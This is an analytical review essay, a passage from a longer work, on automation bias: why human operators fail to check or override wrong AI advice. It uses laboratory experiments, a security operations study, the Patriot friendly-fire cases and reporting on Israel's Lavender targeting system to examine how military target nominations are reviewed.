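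Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than a reasonable increase in trust does. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the researchers regard as a sign of less inspection.

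The last point is weaker than it seems, because if the agents wrote better code, reviewers who inspected it just as carefully would approve more and comment less. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the code improved. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but experience grows with time, so the two are hard to separate. The longer wait doesn't show whether checking declined either, because it includes the time a proposal spends in a queue before anyone opens it.

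Reviewers might also approve more often without checking less, by becoming more willing to say yes to the same evidence. Setter and colleagues saw this kind of threshold shift among radar analysts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that decision thresholds changed over the course of the experiment only among people who received an AI system's recommendations, not among those who received other kinds of support. Counting opened files or images would not reveal such a change.

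## Why do people who have looked at the evidence still accept wrong advice?

A reviewer can open every image behind a nomination and still wrongly approve it. In Manzey and colleagues' two experiments with the AutoCAMS life-support simulation, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had first opened every reading needed to detect the error.

Operators make commission errors (following wrong advice) in three ways: they check the evidence incompletely, look at it without taking it in, or understand it but discount it. A rule that reviewers must open the imagery can prevent only incomplete checks.

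### Same readings, less time

In the first experiment, three groups of 14 students had aids that did different amounts of the work. Six students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed the fault, seven (50%) when it also listed the repair steps, and five (36%) when it carried out the repair. These differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

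When the researchers removed the aid for the final block, the aided students correctly diagnosed about as large a share of the faults as they had at the start, even though they had not needed to diagnose one by themselves for two hours. Lack of practice therefore does not seem to explain the gap.

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely, but as a group they opened about as large a share of the necessary readings as the students who caught the error. Both groups spent the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

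Manzey and colleagues conclude that many of the students who erred kept making the checks they had learned in training but had stopped paying attention to them. They think it less likely that these students deliberately discounted the contradictory evidence, because the students showed no sign of pausing over it.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The average covers the whole period before the first repair order, when students who rejected the diagnosis had to work out the real fault, so some of the slowing may be a result of catching the error. A student who kept to the usual pace might have missed the contradiction, or might have noticed it and dismissed it at once.

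### What the students could report

In the second experiment, the surprise questions about what students had seen help distinguish between these possibilities for the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis.

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Not opened every necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

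Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The flow would have been standard if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The fourth student could not recall how two critical readings compared, despite having opened both, according to the log.

Manzey and colleagues treat all four as cases of looking at the reading without taking it in. But three of them may have taken in the number and then interpreted or remembered it to match the diagnosis. The researchers had judged this kind of confirmation bias unlikely after the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. The difference matters in practice because an inattentive operator may spot the problem if someone makes them look again, while an operator who sees what the aid has led them to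 expect may just see the same thing again.

Eleven errors are too few to show how common each route is. In earlier AutoCAMS studies by Bahner and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully.

AutoCAMS readings also have a definite meaning, which radar images often lack. An analyst who studies an unclear image and relies on a wrong label to interpret it makes a commission error, even though the analyst paid attention and the image did not clearly contradict the label.

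Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the physical feel of the flight contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended a response. The pilots may not have paid attention to what they felt, or they may have trusted the aid more than their own senses.

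### Changing a first answer

In AutoCAMS, the aid gave its diagnosis before students had opened anything. Some researchers reverse the order, so that people answer first, then hear the advice and can change their answer. In these studies, anyone who switches from a correct answer to a wrong one has already looked at the evidence.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this design to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public data came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, from which the researchers selected people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

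Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each limited to ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received an opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could confirm or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

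| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong AI answer, easier rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong, easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The study's summary statistics give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public did. By the lower figures, cadets switched after 8.5% of opinions from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6% from one described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

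Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough detail to determine the answer. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds in which each group would have received any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. That would explain why the rates roughly double in the last row, which comes from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice.

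It also casts doubt on another of their findings, that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. If the AI was right in about half of these rounds, the counts would mean people rejected more than 80% of its correct advice. The counts probably include many participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets judge when to trust the advice, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. A difference in skill could also explain the results. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two options, even with no time limit, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

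Participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is evidence that differences in AI education don't explain who did. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Cadets also changed their answers less often in every condition. This may be because they were more committed to their first answers, which were probably better, rather than much more skilled at recognising bad advice.

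The experiment shows little about how people use evidence after hearing advice. In the researchers' example, the screen for the final answer showed the advice and the participant's earlier answer, but no longer showed the aircraft. Participants apparently had to weigh the advice against their memory of the aircraft, whereas a reviewer of nominations can usually look at the image again.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to 9,000 adults in the 2022 survey, which they report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a modest background, and 16% among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

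But changing an answer can be the right choice. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score, which is sensible. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore have helped people choose when to switch, as well as making them switch less.

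### Simulated strikes and random advice

People changed their minds much more often in a drone strike simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes would kill innocent people, and had shown them pictures of children.

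The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with each participant in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the laboratory, participants who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs (49 against 66 on a 100-point scale). Their confidence did not rise after the change, so they seem to have followed the robot while still in doubt. Online, a plain device that showed its opinion in a text box changed people's answers in 65% of disagreements, almost as often as an animated humanoid did (68%).

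Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets. Participants also could not look at the symbol again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rechecked the evidence.

The researchers call the result overtrust, but whether a person should yield to an adviser depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability a, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the person is right is

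p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

When a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the person will be right in only 22% of cases and should switch to the adviser's answer. If the adviser is guessing, the person will be right in 72% of their disagreements and should keep their own answer.

The robot was guessing, but participants had little chance to discover this because the researchers never told them which answers were right. Frequent disagreement was only a weak clue, since even an adviser who was right 90% of the time would have about a 16% chance of disagreeing with one of these participants in at least six of 12 rounds. But participants also had no record of success to justify their trust. The robot had introduced itself as able to process this kind of image but fallible, and the online participants still rated it as better at the task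 than themselves.

### Negligence or deference?

Suppose one reviewer approves a machine's identification of a "launcher" without opening the image, while another opens it, sees a bus and approves anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the two reviewers have done different kinds of wrong, even if the consequences are identical.

They call the first reviewer's error weak automation bias, which means following a system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. They regard this as negligence when the decision is high-stakes. Strong automation bias means following the system even after attending to such evidence. They regard this as deference, in which the operator treats the system's judgement as more authoritative simply because it comes from the system. Both terms apply only if someone with the operator's training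 could have recognised the contradiction. If an unreasonable workload or lack of time made that impossible, they don't count the error as automation bias.

One objection that Jovchevski and colleagues raise to strong bias concerns the operator's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist whose software classes a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices irregular edges, knows that the patient has smoked for years, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway, assuming the software knows better. The radiologist is acting against their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument works only when the operator is fairly confident, because an unsure operator may have freely decided to trust the system. They still think such trust becomes suspect if it never weakens as errors accumulate.

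They add that institutions can encourage deference. If staff have to write a justification every time they disagree with the software, they may gradually stop seeing themselves as having the authority to decide.

Their other objection bears more directly on targeting. People want a human involved in life-and-death decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons for and against that particular act. An operator who says that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually right has replaced those reasons with a general fact about the system. Jovchevski and colleagues find this more troubling than the same error made by a weapon that people had openly allowed to decide.

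In the AutoCAMS results, the six students with incomplete checks fit weak bias, and the one who knowingly followed the wrong diagnosis fits strong bias. The four who opened the readings but misreported them fit neither very well, because they had consulted the evidence but were apparently unaware of what it showed. The article's abstract defines strong bias as requiring awareness, but its main text requires only that the operator attended to the evidence, which could mean barely registering it. Morally, these four seem more negligent than deferential, because they did not knowingly set anything aside. But a supervisor who inspected their click logs would have found a complete check.

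Participants who changed their first answers are also doubtful examples of strong bias, because Holbrook and colleagues had removed the evidence before the robot spoke, and many of the people in the aircraft survey could hardly do the task. Jovchevski and colleagues rely instead on a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong automation bias.

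Jovchevski and colleagues define trust as excessive when it exceeds the system's real abilities, and they judge this by whether the decisions turned out right. A sceptic could object that the experts were unsure and sensibly took a second opinion, but under this definition the operator's confidence doesn't determine whether trust is excessive.

This reply is hasty, because well-placed trust also produces some bad switches. In the calculation above, a person who always yields to the 90% accurate adviser gives up a correct answer in 22% of disagreements but ends up right in the other 78%. Anyone who counted only the bad switches would call this person biased. The pathologists' switches did slightly more harm than good, but chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

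An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which the article also describes, provides better evidence that people act against their own assessment. Participants in a trust game judged whether another player would cooperate and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. However, these participants were predicting a stranger's behaviour and had no evidence as decisive as a reading that rules out a fault.

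The case for calling deference a bias is strongest when the operator has a specific reason to doubt the system. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who accepts a credit score for an applicant with an irregular income, despite knowing that the data behind the score include too few such people. An analyst would be in a similar position if they accepted a nomination in a snow-covered town from software they knew had learned only from desert images. A good overall record would do little to justify either decision.

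The argument about moral judgement doesn't depend on how often deference leads to errors, but it needs some refinement because a source's reliability is an ordinary reason to believe it, and commanders also rely on the track records of human informants. Jovchevski and colleagues allow an operator to follow the system after critical reflection. Such an operator should be able to explain why the contrary evidence was not decisive. The AutoCAMS researchers questioned the one student who had knowingly followed the wrong diagnosis, and the student could give no clear reason.

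## What makes operators check more, or less?

An operator who never opens a reading needs a different remedy from one who opens it without taking it in. Most remedies researchers have tried aim to get people to open more readings. Researchers have measured how training, warnings and accuracy figures affect checking itself. They have studied two other remedies, asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice and placing source evidence beside the aid's answer, mostly by measuring satisfaction, accuracy or how much of an AI's text people reuse. Nearly all of these experiments concern process control, prescribing, hiring or computer security, not targeting.

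### The effort of a check

In AutoCAMS, the share of necessary steps that students skipped was nearly four times as large for the hardest faults as for the simplest. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check less when checking takes more effort. But effort may not be the only reason. Checking the hardest faults also required students to intervene in the system, and they may have been reluctant to adjust a failing oxygen supply just to test a diagnosis.

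The students whose aid carried out the whole repair skipped the most checks. They also reported the largest drop in workload and immediately became better at recording carbon dioxide levels on time. The aid had freed some of their attention, but they did not use that attention for the hardest checks.

More automation does not always reduce checking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one aid carried out repairs unless the operator vetoed them. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended repairs. But the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study of command-and-control decisions in which wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific decision. That study compared accuracy,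 so it doesn't show whether people checked less.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments from several fields and linked automation bias to how hard it is to verify that an aid is right. They found the bias even when people had no competing tasks, contrary to the usual view. These cases typically involved a diagnosis that was difficult to verify. If they are right, relieving an analyst of other duties may not be enough to prevent the bias. Their evidence is patchy, though, because the studies reported the bias in very different ways and few tested whether it was significant compared with a control condition.

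Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded how medical students used drug references to check whether prescriptions were safe in a simulated electronic prescribing system. In both simple and complex cases, fewer students opened the relevant reference when alert software gave wrong advice than when they had no such software. Less time on the references was associated with more omission and commission errors. Opening a reference was presumably no harder with the software than without it, so the software seems to have reduced checking by making it look unnecessary.

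Harder work does not always lead to more errors. In a related experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often people followed wrong alerts or missed errors the software had not flagged. This can be consistent with Lyell and Coiera's review, because a complicated case may include a prescription that is easy to look up. Nearly doubling the time per check also had only a slight effect in the chemical-plant experiments.

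The break-even rule implies that a check is worth making more often when it takes less effort. A designer can let operators open the image of a nominated target with one click, but finding out whose lorry it shows may still require a request to another source. If effort matters as much as the AutoCAMS results suggest, this is the check operators would be most tempted to skip.

### Training with failures

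Telling people that an aid can fail may affect them less than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who used AutoCAMS, and excluded one for not following instructions. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. Every diagnosis the aid gave in training was correct.

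In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Heard about failures | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

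Students who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more closely when no alarm was showing, and most of them noticed the first fault that the aid missed. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of each group followed the aid's wrong diagnosis.

This was a reasonable response to what they had seen. A missed alarm is evidence that the aid has a low NPV, meaning it is unreliable when it shows no alarm. It is weak evidence about whether the aid's diagnoses will be right, and all the diagnoses in training had been right. An earlier experiment by the same researchers produced the reverse pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them monitor more when no alarm was showing.

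Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can trust one function of an aid while distrusting another. The separation isn't always complete, since false alarms in Wiczorek and colleagues' digit-search task also made students trust the green cue less. But the separation persisted during the AutoCAMS test, where most students still accepted the aid's diagnosis at the fourteenth fault, although it had missed two faults in both groups by then.

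The sample was small, and the 80% must leave out some of the 12 students in that group, because 80% of 12 is not a whole number. The students' usual habits also mattered. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

By the same logic, showing analysts targets that the software missed will mainly teach them to search the imagery it did not flag. To learn to check its nominations, they need to experience false nominations in training.

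### A night without sleep

In another AutoCAMS experiment, operators checked more when they were tired, even though checking takes effort. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and one from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer at night before ordering a repair.

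Near the end of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 working at night. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only eight errors.

The researchers suggest that the tired students knew they were more likely to make mistakes and compensated by being careful. Checking may also have helped them stay awake. The drawback was that they reported more effort at night and responded more slowly in one of the side tasks. An operator supervising several drones might not have the spare capacity to compensate, and results from one sleepless night may not apply to weeks of poor sleep. There is also weak evidence, from questionnaires answered by Wilson and colleagues' Army operators, that tired people may instead defer more to an accurate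 system.

The daytime results also qualify the finding that checking stays high while an aid is right. The seven students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9% for the nine who caught it. The seven also checked less as the session went on, while the nine stayed careful. A group average could therefore hide a decline among the people most likely to accept an error. But the researchers grouped the students by whether they made the error, and seven is too few to show how common such a decline is.

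### Warnings and responsibility

Organisations can issue a written warning more easily than they can retrain people. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages.

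One group read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the dashboard's ratings was essential. A second group read that they were responsible for the decision, that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 detailed pages on applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with eight in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But the transcripts did not reveal the planted errors. The main applicant pages could reveal them, and the warned group spent less time on those pages than the control group did (121 seconds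 against 234 in the first task, and 244 against 285 in the second), although these differences were not significant. A general warning may make people look at more material without directing them to the material that could reveal errors.

The warning did not improve their choices either. On average, every group chose more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). If this also happens with target nominations, a warning could make reviewers more confident without making their reviews better.

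The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices, even though it told people explicitly that they had to verify. By contrast, *Check the box!* summarises flight-simulation experiments by Skitka, Mosier and a colleague in which people made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid more and made better decisions.

One proposed explanation is that accountability helps when people have to justify how they decided, but not when they answer only for the result. This doesn't fit the hiring experiment very well, because participants were reminded that they would be asked about their reasoning. Another possibility is that people in a laboratory already expect the researchers to judge them, so a reminder adds little. If so, accountability might matter more in ordinary work, where nobody may ever examine a particular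 approval.

In another of the flight experiments, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a second reviewer is not necessarily an effective safeguard. People who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify performed better than people who were only prompted to. The summary does not show whether they consulted more instruments.

### Telling operators how accurate the aid is

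Operators can better judge when to check if they know how often the aid is wrong, but it matters which statistics they are given. In the drone experiment that Schuler reanalysed, each of the 60 students was told one of three things about the two aids: their overall accuracy, their hit rates and correct-rejection rates (how often they raised an alarm when there was a threat and stayed silent when there was none), or their PPV and NPV. The table shows how often students checked the drone images after the aid had reported no threat, in the first and second halves of the session.

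| Information given | Poorer aid (NPV 92%) | Better aid (NPV 97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 52% → 49% | 18% → 18% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 57% → 64% | 37% → 40% |
| PPV and NPV | 17% → 14% | 8% → 11% |

The poorer aid was right on 74% of all trials and stayed silent on about 69% of trials without a threat. When it was silent, it was right 92% of the time. This last figure, the NPV, is the one a student needed when deciding whether to check a silent aid. A student who knew only the 69% figure could easily mistake it for the reliability of a silent aid and check far too often.

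The kind of information students received did not significantly affect how often they checked alarms. Students who knew the predictive values scored best overall, so in this experiment better information helped by reducing checks. With target nominations, knowing the PPV could instead increase checks, because overall accuracy can be high even when many nominations are wrong.

Schuler then compared giving information with giving none. Seventy-eight students used an aid with a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. One group received these percentages, another received them as frequencies, and a third received no information. All three groups checked about 65% of alarms in the first quarter of the session and between 40% and 43% in the last. When the aid was silent, students who received frequencies initially checked 48% of the time, compared with about 66% in the other groups, but information had no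 significant overall effect on these checks or on total scores.

Information seemed to help students settle on a strategy sooner. Informed students' rate of checking changed little after the third quarter, while uninformed students were still checking less and less. This comparison is imperfect because Schuler reused the uninformed group from an earlier experiment. Because the aid was moderately accurate, even informed students faced a difficult choice about whether to check.

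More importantly, every student learned the right answer after each trial, so the uninformed ones could work out the aid's accuracy themselves. A stated PPV could be much more useful to people who approve nominations without such feedback, if it came from similar conditions.

### Judging first and seeing the evidence

A system can also withhold its advice until the operator has made a judgement, so that the operator sees the evidence at least once without knowing the advice. *Check the box!* describes a hiring study by Langer and colleagues in which people who examined applicants before receiving an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their abilities than people who received the ranking first. This does not show that they checked the ranking more carefully. In Kahn and colleagues' study, all participants answered first, and some still switched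 to wrong answers after seeing the advice. Because no group saw the advice first, the study can't show whether the order prevented other errors.

The advice is also harder to withhold with target nominations. When an alert brings an image to an analyst, the analyst knows that the software has flagged it, even if the label "launcher" is hidden. To get a more independent judgement, a system would have to mix nominated images with unflagged ones, which would add to the analyst's workload.

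Another approach is to explain the aid's answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to verify the answer independently, because greater verification effort reduces complacency. That reason is nearly true by definition and doesn't tell a designer how to get people to make the effort.

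Some recent systems show operators the source evidence. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts about the computer network indicate real attacks. The researchers built an AI assistant that searches logs and security databases and drafts a report for the analyst to edit and file. At first, the assistant gave its findings only as text, and analysts were unwilling to accept them. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted.

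The median similarity between the assistant's draft and the analyst's final report was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% afterwards. Two reports on the same incident share many words anyway, so a score of about 50% means that the analyst wrote the report from scratch. The size of the increase is uncertain because the first median comes from only three reports, one of which already reused nearly the whole draft, while the second comes from 105. Analysts used the assistant only when they wanted to, and three of them produced 100 of the 108 reports.

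Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to verifiability, meaning that an analyst could confirm a finding without redoing the work. The AI could have invented something in the text, whereas a separate tool captured each screenshot from the source. But the researchers measured how much of the draft analysts reused, not how carefully analysts read the screenshots, so someone who examined every screenshot would score the same as someone who pasted them all in unread. For the analyst who used to repeat every query, the screenshots may even have replaced a more thorough check with a quicker one.

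Some signs suggest that the analysts did more than paste in the assistant's drafts. They added screenshots of their own to 51 of the 108 reports, kept the assistant's verdict in only 72, and deleted its recommended action in 34. In one case, the assistant treated malware mentioned in an alert's background material as if it had been found on the computer, but the analyst closed the case as harmless. Nobody independently re-examined the cases, so the study can't show how many wrong drafts the analysts accepted.

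A screenshot can also be genuine but incomplete, because the assistant chose which pages to look up. An image attached to a target nomination would also be incomplete if the software had cropped out a bus parked beside the launcher.

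## How are machine nominations reviewed in real military operations?

No armed force has published a record of what information its reviewers opened before they approved a machine's nominations. The public evidence, which is best for the oldest case, consists of a few official inquiries, some official statements and, for recent wars, mostly press reports based on anonymous sources.

### What the law and US policy require

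The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, attackers must presume that a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is not in military use if there is doubt. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

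The duty to verify targets falls on planners and decision-makers, who may never see the screen on which an analyst accepts a nomination. If a commander relies on the analyst, the analyst's check is part of how the commander verifies the target. The articles set no minimum time for verification and don't list the evidence to consult. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law requires less of a crew facing an incoming missile than of a planner with a month to study a building.

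The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. A nomination could be part of that information, but the presumption does not settle how far a commander may rely on it without raw data. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't obviously cover software that recommends a target for people to attack by other means. US doctrine also includes vetting, a step for testing the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as optional.

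### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attribute an "unacceptable number" of such friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks.

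Patriot crews fought ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, in which operators monitor the system and it fires unless somebody intervenes. An operator who checks nothing has therefore in effect approved the launch. Hawley and colleagues also treat air defence as a kind of process control. The AutoCAMS experiments may therefore apply more directly to a Patriot crew than to an analyst studying drone imagery.

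In the Tornado case, the crew decided to fire. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the loss of the aircraft, ZG710, their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading towards them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and launched. They had about a minute to decide.

The crew made the check that was available, but it could not reveal the error because the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed. A fuller picture of the air traffic might have revealed it, but the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Waiting would have been hard, however, because the crew believed that a missile was about to hit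 them.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 report on Patriot that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. The board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Threats this rare lower the PPV. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, for a PPV of 69%.

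### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claim of rubber-stamping comes from Yuval Abraham's article *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine (April 2024). Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender, an AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza.

One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only required check was that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Reviewers could do this by listening to the person's voice, and they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen that person.

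According to the officers, the army allowed this after staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said that reviewers checked more at first and then came to rely on the system. This resembles the loop in which correct advice leads to less checking, except that people in the laboratory skipped checks they were supposed to make, whereas the army had reportedly stopped requiring them.

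The check on sex could have removed very few errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 20 of the wrong ones are women. Rejecting the women leaves 80 wrong nominations among 980, so the PPV rises only from 90% to about 92%. The check would miss a common error the officers described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed fresh evidence of who was carrying the phone. The officers also said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a militant that included police and civil-defence workers, so the 90% found in the sample may not have lasted.

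The Israeli military rejected these claims in a statement The Guardian published the same day, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database in Gaza*. The military said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

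The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but both could be partly true about checking, because officers may not do what a directive requires. Outsiders can't settle the matter without review records. The 20-second figure is one unnamed person's estimate of their own practice, not a measured average for the whole army.

### What a short review proves

A short review time can prove that a reviewer skipped a particular check. If reading the reports behind a nomination takes at least five minutes, a reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds has not read them. But 20 seconds is enough time to decide whether a voice is male. If the officers' account is accurate, the bigger problem was what they had to check, and spending longer on the same check would have made little difference.

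Review time at one stage also doesn't show what happened at the others. A quick final approval would be less worrying if another analyst had already studied the raw data, but the officers said that nobody had to do so for junior suspects. The process also included an assessment of the likely harm to bystanders, which does not test whether the target is a militant.

A short review doesn't show that the reviewer was overworked either. The officer who gave the 20-second figure reported handling dozens of targets a day, and even 60 reviews of that length take only 20 minutes. Other duties may have filled the day, but the number of nominations alone would not have prevented longer reviews.

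Totals for a whole campaign are even less informative. According to The Decoder, the US military's Maven system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. But if 100 reviewers were on duty around the clock (about 300 people in eight-hour shifts), they could have spent almost two and a half hours on each target. Analysts had also examined many of the fixed sites years earlier.

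### The school in Minab

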